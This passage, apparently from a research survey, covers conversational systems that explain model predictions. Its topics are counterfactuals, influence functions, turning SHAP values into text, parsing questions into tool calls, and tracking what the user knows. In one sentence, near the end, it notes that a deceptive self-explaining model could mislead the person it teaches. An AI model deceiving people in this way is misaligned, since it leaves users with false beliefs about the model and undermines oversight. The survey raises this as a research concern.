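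An adversarial example shows that the model is fragile at one point, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the new text and checking that the meaning hasn't changed. The example does not show why the model got the original right or how often it fails in this way. Most methods look for the error that is easiest to produce, which may not be the one that matters. Madsen and colleagues remark that it might be more interesting to discover that replacing a women's chess club with a men's changes the label, but the usual methods can't be steered towards such cases.

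The counterfactual explanation in its current form comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that changes the output. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, that means finding the altered input $c$ that solves

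$$\min_{c}\; d(x,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. Programs often solve a softer version, in which they minimise the sum of two penalties, one for missing the desired output and one for moving away from the original input.

This definition does not mention the right answer, so replacing *best* with *finest* would satisfy it. That swap would even be preferable under the definition, because it alters one word and barely touches the meaning. Madsen and colleagues' extra condition makes sense if the explainee wants to know what the model considers a negative review, but a mediator should drop it if the explainee wants to know how little it would take to change the verdict. The condition also affects how large the change must be. In the survey's illustration, changing *best* to *worst* leaves the review just positive, at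 0.59, and the label changes only when *unpredictable* also becomes *predictable*.

Language models can now write the altered texts, but these texts often fail to change the explained model's output. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, therefore use a loop in which a language model proposes a counterfactual, the explained model classifies it, and the language model tries again with feedback if the label has not changed. The feedback can be the explained model's confidence, a list of the words with the highest attributions, a written critique, or all of these. The loop stops at the first success, because further editing can undo it. With one language model as the writer, a single request changed the label of 16.4% of news articles, while the loop with combined feedback changed 97.5%. However, the average similarity to the original text fell from 0.86 to 0.47 on a scale where 1 means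 the same. Many of the successful edits were therefore much larger than the smallest change that the definition requires.

A counterfactual identifies one change that would alter the output. It doesn't rank the features or rule out other changes that would also work. It describes the model rather than the applicant's life, and Wachter and colleagues stress that producing one doesn't require knowledge of cause and effect in the world. Earning a higher income might require a new job, which would change other entries on the application and perhaps the decision.

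### Training examples and generated reasons

Influential examples explain a prediction by pointing to texts the model learned from. The direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much worse the model does on the review in question. Repeating this for thousands of examples would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from the model as it stands:

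$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\tilde{x})$$

$\Delta L$ is the estimated rise in the model's error on the review $x$ if the training example $\tilde{x}$ were removed, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The two gradients describe how each text would change the model's internal numbers during training, and $H$ describes how the error curves as those numbers change. Roughly, a training example has a large influence if it changed those numbers in a direction that affects the error on this review.

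Madsen and colleagues report a test in which researchers removed the most influential 10% of the training examples and retrained the model. Its performance fell significantly more than when they removed a random 10% or the least influential 10%, so the estimates pick out examples that matter. The method is too slow to answer questions in real time, though searching only part of the training data helps. A faster alternative, TracIn, needs copies of the model saved during training, which the developers of a separate mediator may not have.

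An influential example can help someone find a mislabelled training text or a pattern that the model picked up by accident, but it reveals little about which words in the new review the model responded to. An explainee can see that both comedies are called "unpredictable" and guess that this is the connection, but the basic method does not test that guess.

A generated rationale is a sentence written by a language model to explain a prediction. One early system, CAGE, was trained on explanations by crowd workers, who did not know how the explained model worked. Its developers found that it produced nearly the same explanations whether or not it had received the answer it was supposed to explain. An explainee can learn from such a rationale what reason a person might give for the label, but needs other evidence to learn what the model did. Feldhus and colleagues nonetheless allow the conversation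 to open with a rationale, which is reasonable only if the mediator presents it as a guess for the explainee to test.

### Which explanation to give

A specific question largely determines which type of explanation to use. Someone who asks what to change needs a counterfactual, and someone who suspects bad training data needs influential examples. An open question such as "Why?" leaves the mediator more choice. Even within one type, there may be dozens of explanations to choose from.

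Feldhus and colleagues suggest treating the choice of explanation as a search guided by the criteria people use to pick one cause out of many. They take these criteria from Miller. Four of the criteria fit the film review.

- Abnormality: people prefer to mention an unusual cause. If *best* appears in half of all reviews and *unpredictable* in hardly any, *unpredictable* may be the more informative word to mention.
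- Necessity: without the cause, the output would have been different. Neither word passes, because the score is 0.60 without *best* and 0.80 without *unpredictable*.
- Sufficiency: the cause is enough to produce the output. Both words pass, since either alone keeps the score above 0.50.
- Robustness: the cause would still produce the output if other things were slightly different. *Best* does better here, because its 0.80 leaves more room for a discouraging word elsewhere in the review.

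The criteria conflict, so a designer has to decide how much weight to give each. Choosing a group of features can reduce the conflict. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that a group can be sufficient without being necessary, because important features may remain outside it. It proposes searching for a small group that is both, with an adjustable balance between sufficiency and necessity. In the invented example, *best* and *unpredictable* together come close to being both. With them the score is 0.95, and without them it falls to 0.50, which no longer favours "positive".

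Picking a method within a type is harder, because methods meant to answer the same question can disagree. Mothilal and colleagues examined a model that predicted hospital admission from more than 200 features. LIME gave most importance to the patient's main complaint, while SHAP gave most to demographic features. A third ranking, which counted how often each feature changed in a set of counterfactuals, favoured information from triage. A doctor's understanding of the model could therefore depend on which method the mediator ran. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave this decision to the system's designer, who has to weigh each method's speed, software quality and assumptions. When methods conflict on a case that matters, it seems better for the mediator to tell the explainee than to pick one silently.

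The counterfactual with the smallest change is not always the best one to report. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones, chosen with regard to what the person can change. DiCE, one of the programs that Mothilal and colleagues used, automates part of this by scoring counterfactuals higher when they differ from one another. To keep its replies short, a mediator can give one counterfactual and save the rest for follow-up questions.

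Some systems generate many candidate explanations and then discard most of them, so the quality of the result depends on the filter. Feldhus and colleagues describe a system in which one language model writes many explanations and another, trained on people's ratings, keeps those that people would find acceptable. This filter selects for plausibility but does not check whether an explanation is true of the model. Polyjuice, a program that Madsen and colleagues discuss, generates altered sentences without using the explained model, then keeps those that most change that model's prediction. It also marks down changes that the attribution scores would lead one to expect, which favours counterfactuals from which the explainee learns something new.

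### From scores to sentences

The chosen method returns a list of numbers or an edited text. Turning this output into an answer is a separate step, which Feldhus and colleagues call verbalisation.

The simplest way to put an explanation into words is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the results. A template always copies numbers accurately, and a developer can read all the possible sentences in advance. It can still mislead, because its author has to choose the words before seeing the results. For example, "The decision was mainly due to ___" overstates the role of one feature if the top two are almost equally important.

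*XAgent* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) tries to keep the accuracy of templates without their stiffness. Its mediator answers questions about a model that rates credit applicants. It fills in a template and passes the result to the language model Llama 2, with instructions to improve the language, add and omit nothing, and leave anything in square brackets unchanged. The rewritten text was more varied but not always better. One request for the applicant's sex listed the options before telling the user to choose from the following values, and lists of values appeared sometimes in square brackets and sometimes in round ones. These faults are small, but they show that a language model may change text it has been told to leave unchanged.

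Newer systems often use a language model instead of a template. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual sequence: compute the SHAP values, rank them by size, put the top features into a prompt with some background, and have the model write the text. The paper calls the text a narrative if it connects the features to the decision as causes and effects, and a description if it only restates the scores. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which general users found narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. This finding is about how plausible the narratives seemed, and a narrative that misreported the scores might have been just as convincing.

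*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) sorts the errors a language model can make when putting an explanation into words into errors of rank, sign and value. One of its examples, a narrative about whether a student will pass an exam, contains all three. The narrative swaps the ranks of going out and past failures, presents weekend drinking as counting in the student's favour when it counted against, and gives the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4.

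To catch such errors, He and Martens use a language model to extract the rank, direction and value that the narrative gives for each feature, and ordinary code to compare these with the SHAP table. If they differ, the writer receives a note such as "the sign of this feature is wrong" and revises the text. In their best set-up, this cut the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3 out of 100.

The check has gaps that matter more in conversation than in a test. It counts a missing number as correct, so a narrative with "many failures" instead of "five" can pass. More importantly, it does not cover the reasons a language model adds to connect the facts. In one narrative from the study, five past failures lower the chance of passing because they indicate low engagement with school. The SHAP table supports the lower chance, but the link to engagement is the language model's guess, and the text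 does not mark it as one. He and Martens tried an automatic measure of how plausible the writing was, but dropped it because its results were uninformative.

A badly worded template makes the same mistake in every conversation, so the developer can fix it for good once someone notices it. A language model's mistakes vary from one occasion to the next, and its fluent prose gives the explainee no reason to suspect them. For a decision as serious as a loan, a sensible compromise is to have code set the numbers, directions and order, and the language model write only the words around them. The developer should also instruct the model not to explain why a feature matters unless a method has supplied the reason, and check that it complies.

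### Stating how reliable an explanation is

The type of explanation determines what a mediator can tell the explainee about its accuracy. The mediator can run the model once to verify that a counterfactual or an adversarial example changes the output, then report that it has done so. Confirming that a training example was influential would require retraining the model. The mediator usually can't check a single generated rationale by rerunning the model.

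Attributions fall in between, because a mediator can test whether a ranking predicts the model's behaviour. *CafGa* (2025), a tool for explaining language models, removes parts of the input in order of their attribution, plots how the prediction changes and uses the area under the curve as a fidelity score. In the film review, removing *best* and then *unpredictable* lowers the model's score from 0.95 to 0.60 and then to 0.50. Removing them in the opposite order lowers it from 0.95 to 0.80 and then to 0.50. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the areas are about 0.66 and 0.76. A smaller area means the score falls sooner, so the ranking that puts *best* first is better. A loan officer can do little with "0.66" but could use a comparison, such as whether removing the top-ranked entries changes the model's score more than removing random ones.

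A mediator can also report how much it has left out. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, measures the share of total attribution that belongs to the factors mentioned in its narrative, which averaged 94%. Such a figure helps a mediator keep an explanation short without implying that it is complete. A loan officer who reads "These three entries make up about half of the total" knows there is more to ask about. Repeating the calculation gives a third kind of evidence. If debt ranks first in 19 runs out of 20, the mediator can say so, but if debt and employment keep switching ranks, it should not call either one the main reason.

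Lakkaraju and colleagues include a sample conversation that shows why figures are more useful than assurances. The user asks why a model rated a group of women over 65 as being at high risk of lung cancer. The mediator replies that it was mostly because they smoked, but also because they lived in large cities, and adds that it is highly confident because the explanations have high fidelity. When the user is surprised about the cities, the mediator runs another analysis and reports that changing this feature can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 women. The second reply is much more informative because it confirms that living in a city matters to the model and shows that this change would not have altered the prediction for the other 11 women.

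None of these measures covers the wording. The checker built by He and Martens does, but a "100% faithful" result means only that the narrative matches the SHAP table, which may itself be a poor account of the model. Before a mediator can vouch for an answer, it needs to check both that the text matches the explanation and that the explanation matches the model.

A mediator may best convey how reliable an explanation is by plainly stating the limits of its scope. For the invented film review, a mediator could reply, "*Best* and *unpredictable* raised the positive score from 0.50 to 0.95, and *best* accounted for most of the increase. Without *best*, the review would still have counted as positive." Four runs of the model support both sentences, and the second prevents the most likely misunderstanding of the first, that the review counted as positive only because of *best*.

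## Understanding what the person is asking

A mediator needs a parser to understand questions. The parser turns free text into an operation, which is a command that ordinary code can run on the model being explained. It also fills in details, such as which input to use or how many words to list.

Suppose a person has just learned that *best* and *unpredictable* mattered most in the review "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", and then types "What if we removed the word *best*?"

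1. The parser chooses the operation: edit the input, then predict again.
2. It fills in the details. The edit is a deletion and the word is *best*. The explainee did not name a text, so the parser takes the review under discussion.
3. The result is a command such as `remove(review, "best")` followed by `predict`.
4. Code deletes the word and runs the model on what is left. With the invented scores from the previous section, the positive score falls from 0.95 to 0.60.
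5. The mediator replies, "Without *best*, the score falls to 0.60, and the review still counts as positive."

Deleting *best* leaves "the year 's and most unpredictable comedy", so the model's output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing word. A person editing the sentence would also delete "and". The mediator can delete just *best* or both words, but it should show the explainee the text it used.

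Similar questions can require different operations. "How much did *best* contribute?" requires a feature attribution, while "How would *best* have to change to flip the prediction?" requires a search through possible replacements. If the parser confuses these questions, the person gets a true statement about the model that doesn't answer their question.

### Kinds of question

Feldhus and colleagues divide follow-up questions into four kinds, three of which come from Weld and Bansal.

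| Kind of follow-up | Example for the film review | What the mediator must change |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | "What if we added 'but far too long' at the end?" | The text that the model receives |
| Narrowing the scope | "What change in the second half would flip the prediction?" | The part of the text it searches |
| Changing the comparison class | "Which words count towards negative instead of positive?" | The output it explains |
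| Changing the explanation method | "Could you show me LIME instead of Shapley values?" | The method it runs |

Feldhus and colleagues added the last kind mainly for developers, since few other people would know to ask for LIME. Changing the comparison class reveals little when a model has only two classes, because anything that raises the probability of "positive" lowers that of "negative" by the same amount. Changing it is more useful when a model classifies pictures as spiders, beetles, bees or flies.

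For a wider range of questions, designers often turn to the XAI Question Bank, which Liao, Gruen and Miller compiled in 2020 from interviews with practitioners. It covers questions about the model, its data and its context. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived 11 functions from the bank. One returns the prediction, and the others answer questions such as why the model gave this output, why not another, what would change the output, what could change without affecting it, and how well the model performs. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes using a language model to match each question to a type in the bank and pass it to a program that specialises in that type.

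### Translating questions into a formal language

TalkToModel's formal command language has 24 operations, including filtering the data, changing a feature, ranking features and finding counterfactuals. A question about patients over 30 becomes a filter on age followed by a prediction.

To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, covering diabetes, credit and reoffending, and had crowd workers rephrase them. After discarding poor versions, they had 146 to 200 questions per dataset. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the intended command exactly.

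They compared two ways of preparing a language model for the task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, while few-shot prompting includes some examples in the request. A fine-tuned T5 model translated between 63.5% and 76.8% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset. GPT-J with few-shot prompting translated 40.0% to 44.7% correctly at best. Even the smallest T5 model, with about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-J, was more accurate. But on questions that combined operations in ways missing from the training examples, the best T5 model's accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%.

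TalkToModel also blocks any word that would break the rules of its command language as the model writes a command. This guarantees that the command will run, but it may still not match what the person asked.

*InterroLang* (2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that process text and trained its parser in a way that needs less computation. The training updates only adapters, which are small modules added to a language model, and leaves the model's other parameters fixed. One adapter model identifies the requested operation and another picks out details such as an ID number. On questions people typed during a user study, this parser scored 79.3% to 84.3%. Fine-tuning a different model gave 66.7% to 75.9%, and few-shot prompting gave 67.1% to 72.5%.

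A year later, few-shot prompting had caught up. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) published 1,179 questions with their translations, covering 31 operations, and tested seven language models. The largest, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 83.2% with few-shot prompting and TalkToModel's method of enforcing the grammar. Another method had the model choose the operation first, then showed it detailed examples of that operation. Its score rose from 68.1% to 93.8% when code also checked the form of each command against a template, including the names and order of its details.

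Most of the remaining errors were also in the details. Every model failed on "Top 3 important features for id 3!", whichever method it used. Some translations specified LIME although the user had not named an explanation method, and others listed all the features instead of three. The extra features are only a nuisance, but an unrequested explanation method is more serious because methods can rank the features differently.

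A parser can also only choose from the operations it has. None of CoXQL's 31 operations deletes a word of the explainee's choice, so even a perfect parser could not translate "What if we removed the word *best*?" into them. *InterroLang* accepts new texts, but the explainee would have to type out the shortened review themselves and ask for a prediction.

### Language models that call tools

Newer mediators mostly use tool calling. The developer briefly describes what each function does and what information it needs. A language model receives these descriptions with the question and the conversation so far, and returns the name of a function and the information it needs in a fixed format. Ordinary code then runs the function. Developers don't have to invent a formal language or collect training questions. For example, adapting *Explainability Assistant* from energy consumption to heart disease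 only required rewriting the descriptions.

XAgent contains a large language model, Llama 2, but uses it only to reword replies and define terms. A separate classifier, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the XAI Question Bank, matches each user's question to a reference question.

The first version of Xuan and colleagues' mediator uses a simple form of tool calling. For example, if someone asks which features contributed most to a prediction, its language model selects local feature importance.

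*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) can plan several steps. It takes 18 types of explanation from earlier research and assigns tools to each. Three copies of a language model, set to different levels of randomness, propose sequences of tools, and a further request merges them into one plan. When a user of a film recommender asked to change the rating of *Inception* to 5, the system first looked up the film's ID number, which the rating tool required, and then changed the rating. The paper presents case studies but no accuracy score, so it is hard to say how often such plans are right.

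Two mediators from 2026 have parsing scores. *Explainability Assistant* has 20 functions, and its developers tested four language models on two sets of 100 questions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced exactly the expected function calls for 94% of one set and 93% of the other. GPT-5-mini scored 74% and 79%, about the same as the older Llama 3.3, so a recent model does not guarantee good parsing.

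Nguyen, Wang and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. It chose the right function for 86% of 462 single questions and for 88% to 96% of questions in three sets of conversations, which had only 26 to 40 questions each. These figures come from more lenient scoring than the others, because it ignores the details, which the models tested on CoXQL struggled to get right.

| System | Parser | Accuracy |
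|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel, 2022 | Fine-tuned T5 | 63.5–76.8% |
| *InterroLang*, 2023 | BERT with adapters | 79.3–84.3% |
| CoXQL, 2024 | Few-shot Llama 3 with template checks | 93.8% |
| *Explainability Assistant*, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash calling tools | 93–94% |
| SimXAI, 2026 | 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 calling tools | 86–96% (function only) |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each system has its own operations and mostly its own questions. *Explainability Assistant* contrasts its 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the 94% is for energy use and the 76.8% is for diabetes. Language models also wrote most of *Explainability Assistant*'s test questions and people then corrected them, so they may be tidier than what a user in a hurry would type.

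Still, parsing has clearly improved, probably in large part because language models have. The accuracy of few-shot prompting rose from 40.0–44.7% with GPT-J to 83.2% with Llama 3. Neither of the 2026 tests used a model close to today's strongest, so a mediator built now could well do better. The advantage of tool calling over a formal language is mainly convenience, since CoXQL's best parser was as accurate in 2024 as *Explainability Assistant* is now.

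### What still goes wrong

Some questions are too vague to have one correct translation. Someone who asks "Why did this applicant score so low?" may want to know which entries lowered the score, how the applicant compares with a successful one, or what to change. Tests that compare each translation with a single expected command cannot show whether a parser recognises this kind of ambiguity.

*InterroLang* asks for clarification when several operations seem about equally likely, or when a necessary detail is missing. XAgent suggests the five most similar questions from its bank when its confidence is low. Asking the user is safer than guessing, but it can be tiresome. In one conversation, XAgent told a user that the loan would be refused, and when the user asked, "Why?", it replied that it was not sure it understood and offered a list of questions. Most people would have known what the user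 meant. It might be better to answer the most likely interpretation immediately and mention the alternative.

Other questions are clear, but the mediator has no tool that can answer them. It should then say so, but systems sometimes try to answer questions they have no tool for, or decline questions they could answer. When a user of *InterroLang* asked how to change an input to get a different prediction, the system replied that this was probably outside its expertise, although it has an operation for that purpose.

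The opposite mistake, answering without a tool when one is needed, is more dangerous. When SimXAI's language model selects no tool, it answers from general knowledge. That is fine for "What does accuracy mean?" but not for "Does the model treat older applicants worse?" Without an analysis of the explained model, the answer could only be a guess, and it might read just like an answer from a tool. XAgent's developers accept some of this risk for definitions, where they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. But for questions about the explained model, a mediator should decline unless a tool has supplied the answer.

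The hardest failure to notice is a wrong translation that runs without an error. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues give an example from TalkToModel. A user asked what the diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and learned that the patient was still unlikely to have diabetes. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. The model and the analysis both worked correctly, but the user had meant glucose, and with glucose at 105 the model still predicted no diabetes.

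Such errors matter in practice. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer with their own, left the model and explanation methods unchanged, and had 30 people use both versions. People correctly answered 92.1% of the questions they attempted with the new version, compared with 59.0% with the original. Better parsing may not explain all of the improvement, because the new layer also wrote the replies.

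### Showing how the mediator read the question

An explainee can catch a wrong translation only if the mediator shows the translation. TalkToModel does this by repeating the conditions in its answer, as in "On data with age greater than 30.0, the model predicts". Its answer about body mass index gave glucose as 50 and body mass index as 105, so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake. However, participants in the 30-person study had these restatements and still got many answers wrong, which suggests that restating the question is not enough.

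*Explainability Assistant* describes what it is about to do, such as predict the consumption for sample 42 and explain which features influenced the prediction most. It also lists the functions it will run. The list is useful because the language model's description might not match the functions it has chosen.

ECHO gives users the most control, letting them inspect the plan, add or remove tools, and correct the values for a new prediction before anything runs. But the plan is a list of tools, which a patient or loan applicant can hardly judge. In one case study, someone asked why a man named Bob was at risk of heart disease. The three copies of the language model proposed different plans, each with a plausible justification, and only one would have led to a correct answer. The values are much easier to check, since a patient can see that a blood pressure is wrong without understanding the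 tools. Vanbrabant and colleagues have not yet tested whether users catch such errors, and they ran their case studies without correcting any plans.

XAgent shows alternative readings only when its confidence is low, so when it misreads a question with high confidence, the person gets an answer to the wrong question. A safer design would use code to restate every question from the command that actually ran, in words the explainee uses. For the film review, the restatement could be as short as "With *best* deleted". The mediator would need to ask for confirmation only when two readings were about equally likely and would lead to different answers.

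## Keeping track of the conversation and the person's knowledge

A mediator that treats every question as the first can answer badly even when it parses the question correctly. It therefore has to maintain a dialogue state, which records what it and the explainee have said, and a user model, which records what the explainee knows, expects and wants. It also has to estimate the explainee's mental model, which is their picture of how the explained model works.

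Suppose the mediator has just named *best* and *unpredictable* as the words that mattered most in the film review. The explainee asks, "What happens without the first one?" The dialogue state shows that the first word was *best*, so the mediator deletes it, runs the model again and replies that the positive score falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The explainee then asks, "Is 0.60 bad?" She evidently doesn't know the cut-off, so the mediator replies that any score above 0.50 counts as positive. It also records this gap in her knowledge in the user model, and from then on gives the verdict along with the score. She then types, "I see, it just counts compliments." This remark gives the parser no question to translate, but it reveals her mental model, and the mediator can reply that changing *best* to *finest*, another compliment, turns the review negative.

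The dialogue state is the easiest of the three to keep. Feldhus and colleagues note that dialogue systems have traditionally stored it as a list of slots and values. If TalkToModel had kept such a list, with the entries "feature: glucose" and "value: 50", it could have avoided treating a new glucose value as a body mass index.

### The moves in an explanation

The dialogue state should also show where the conversation stands, for example whether the explainee has accepted the last answer or is disputing it. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) worked out the possible positions from 398 explanation dialogues, which they found in transcripts of journalists' interviews, United States Supreme Court cases, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each piece of dialogue by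 hand, for instance as a why-question, an explanation or an argument, then grouped the labels and drew a diagram of which could follow which. They turned the diagram into a formal protocol in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

A typical dialogue under this protocol goes as follows.

1. The explainee asks a question.
2. The explainer either asks for clarification or gives an explanation.
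3. The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes what the explainer said.
4. A follow-up question leads to a further explanation. A dispute opens an argument, which the other side can concede or counter.
5. The dialogue ends, or it returns from the argument to explaining.

The explainer can also start the dialogue by giving an explanation that nobody requested. The protocol has an inner loop for repeated explanations about the original question and an outer loop that starts a new dialogue when someone raises a new topic. A mediator could use this distinction to decide how long to remember details. "The first one" probably still means *best* while the conversation stays in the inner loop, but it may not after a change of topic.

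The philosopher Douglas Walton's earlier theoretical model had a separate stage, the examination, to establish whether an explanation has succeeded. Madumal and colleagues did not find this stage in their transcripts, where people indicated that they had understood and the conversation moved on. Madumal and colleagues also say that Walton's model lacks loops, so it does not capture an explainee who keeps coming back to the same point.

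The examination may be missing because of the choice of transcripts. About two-thirds of the dialogues came from interviews and court cases, where the person answering rarely checks whether the journalist or judge has understood. In transcripts the computer scientist Alison Cawsey had collected earlier, people explaining electronic circuits did check, for instance by asking whether the listener knew a concept before deciding how to explain it. A mediator is more like these explainers than like someone being interviewed.

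To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye-tracking data, and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one dialogue, the agent predicted that the opponent would extend a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, because the opponent kept looking at that path. The player said the opponent was going to El Paso instead. The agent conceded, since the opponent's gaze had now settled there.

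Of the 101 dialogues in the test, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke it because players made moves in parallel, for example by asking a follow-up question and then starting an argument without waiting for the answer. The result is weaker than it looks because a hidden person wrote the agent's messages and followed the protocol, so half of each conversation was bound to fit. The test shows that people can talk within these rules, but it doesn't show that the rules help them understand anything.

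The protocol also doesn't track what the explainee has come to believe. The formal framework behind it includes commitments, the claims each speaker has accepted, but Madumal and colleagues left them out because they couldn't observe commitments in their data.

### Recording what the explainee knows

Cawsey's EDGE, a program that explained how circuits work, was one of the first systems to keep a user model during an explanation. *Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) describes how EDGE planned the content of the explanation on one level and the dialogue on another, so that it could deal with an interruption and then resume where it had stopped.

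Carberry describes EDGE's user model in a review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*. EDGE had a list of the concepts in its subject and marked each one according to whether the user knew it or might know it. Users first stated their level of expertise, and EDGE filled in the list with what people at that level typically know. A user's reply could then change the entry for one concept, or change the user's presumed level and with it many entries.

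Under this approach, the bank's mediator would start by marking "debt ratio" as known to a new loan officer and "feature attribution" as unknown. If the officer then asked a well-informed question about SHAP, the mediator would mark SHAP as known and probably raise her overall level too. EDGE used a list like this to leave out what the user already knew, choose between ways of explaining, and decide when to ask the user directly. If an explanation failed, it could withdraw an assumption about the user and plan again. Its interface was its weakness, because users chose from menus and had little control over the direction of the explanation.

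EDGE mostly tracked knowledge, but people differ in other ways that matter. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that explains the board game Quarto and estimates four traits of the explainee: expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. It also estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the explainee understands each fact about the game. The explainee can click on a happy or unhappy face or type a question, and the program updates its estimates using the rules of probability. It also treats slow typing with many deletions as a sign of high mental load.

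These estimates affect what the program does next. For instance, it can introduce a new fact as a plain statement or as a comparison with another game, such as chess. Robrecht and colleagues assign each option an expected level of understanding:

$$u_{\text{statement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E}{2c}\right) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{comparison}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E^2}{c}\right)$$

$E$ is the explainee's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. For a simple fact and a beginner with $E = 0.2$, the statement scores 0.55 and the comparison 0.52. For an expert with $E = 0.8$, the scores are 0.70 and 0.82. The two are equal at $E = 0.5$, and comparisons score higher above that level. This makes sense because a comparison with chess only helps someone who knows chess.

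When a person says nothing, the program treats the silence as a sign that they probably understood if they usually speak up, or that they may have missed the point if they rarely respond.

Robrecht and colleagues tested the program on simulated explainees, with 140 conversations for each. The program took about 135 steps on average to explain the game to an explainee who gave frequent and mostly positive feedback, and about 482 steps for one who gave mostly negative feedback. So the program adapts to the explainee, but it estimates the explainee's level of understanding with formulas that its designers chose, and a simulated explainee has no understanding to check those estimates against.

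A language model can do without an explicit record because it receives the whole conversation as input. If the explainee has written "I've never heard of Shapley values", the model can take this into account without a predefined list of concepts. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested how well this works with 277 people and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The topics were Quarto, sleep and black holes, not AI models. Some participants talked to a model instructed only to explain, and others to one instructed to monitor their understanding and adapt to it.

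With the longer instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and asked more checking questions, but it adapted its explanations inconsistently. Fichtel and colleagues compared the model's explanations before and after a participant signalled that they had not understood, in 14 dialogues. The later explanations should have been simpler. By a standard measure of reading difficulty, they were about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. Fourteen dialogues are too few for precise figures, and Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, which may adapt better. Still, the study shows that a model can ask about someone's understanding without making good use of the answer.

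When adaptation fails in this way, an implicit record makes it hard to find out why. Fichtel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misjudged what people understood or had judged it correctly and then explained badly. With an explicit list, a developer could look up what the model had recorded about the person's knowledge. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a design that combines the two approaches. One language model drafts an explanation of what a robot did, and a second revises it to suit a stored record of what the user knows. If the record contains nothing relevant, the user gets the full draft. If a mediator used this design, a developer could compare the two versions to check that the revision changed only the wording and the amount of detail, not the facts.

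### Models that set out to teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give the user model a larger role than helping the mediator to answer. In "agentic interpretability", a language model builds a user model to help a person understand the language model itself over a many-turn conversation. The language model takes the initiative, as a teacher would. It can offer a clarification that nobody asked for, suggest something to explore or change its approach when the person seems confused. The person in turn forms a better mental model of the language model.

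Kim and colleagues argue that a system needs a user model because without one it would have to guess what each person needs or cover every possibility at length. People would also have to keep reminding it, for example, that they don't know string theory. The researchers also think a good mental model is worth having for its own sake, not just for fixing errors, because people may otherwise fall behind as AI systems become more capable.

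One of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, is a chess program that can use strategies no human has discovered. A language model built on it might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and explain each new idea in small steps.

Most of these proposals concern self-explaining models, and they depend on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is supposed to teach, and they recommend inspecting a model's internals for high-stakes safety work. They also concede that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They hope a person and a model can work out the reasons together, with the person proposing test cases and the model showing what it does.

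*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person's questions become part of the method that produces the explanation, so the result depends on the path the conversation takes. Two people who ask about the same output in a different order may come away with different accounts of it. This makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare.

Kim and colleagues had described much the same problem, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the person's replies are part of the procedure, not just feedback on it. Even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project will prefer different kinds of explanation, and a language model may respond quite differently to two nearly identical questions. Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models to stand in for people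 during development. They would judge a method by its results, such as whether people can predict what the model will do or improve it in the way they wanted.

They also consider the complaint that a conversation, unlike a chart, leaves nothing behind for others to examine. They propose ending the conversation with a summary, like the minutes of a meeting. This lets others read the conclusions but not check whether they are true.

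The objection is weaker against a mediator that runs tools. Two loan officers may ask different questions about the same application, but if the mediator logs the commands it runs, anyone can rerun them and compare the results. The course of each conversation still determines which facts the officer learns, so one may hear about debt and the other about employment. A mediator could reduce this difference by ending every conversation with the same few results, whatever the person asked.

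### When is an explanation finished?

Miller asked how an explainer can know that an explanation has finished. Feldhus and colleagues call this a potential roadblock for mediators.

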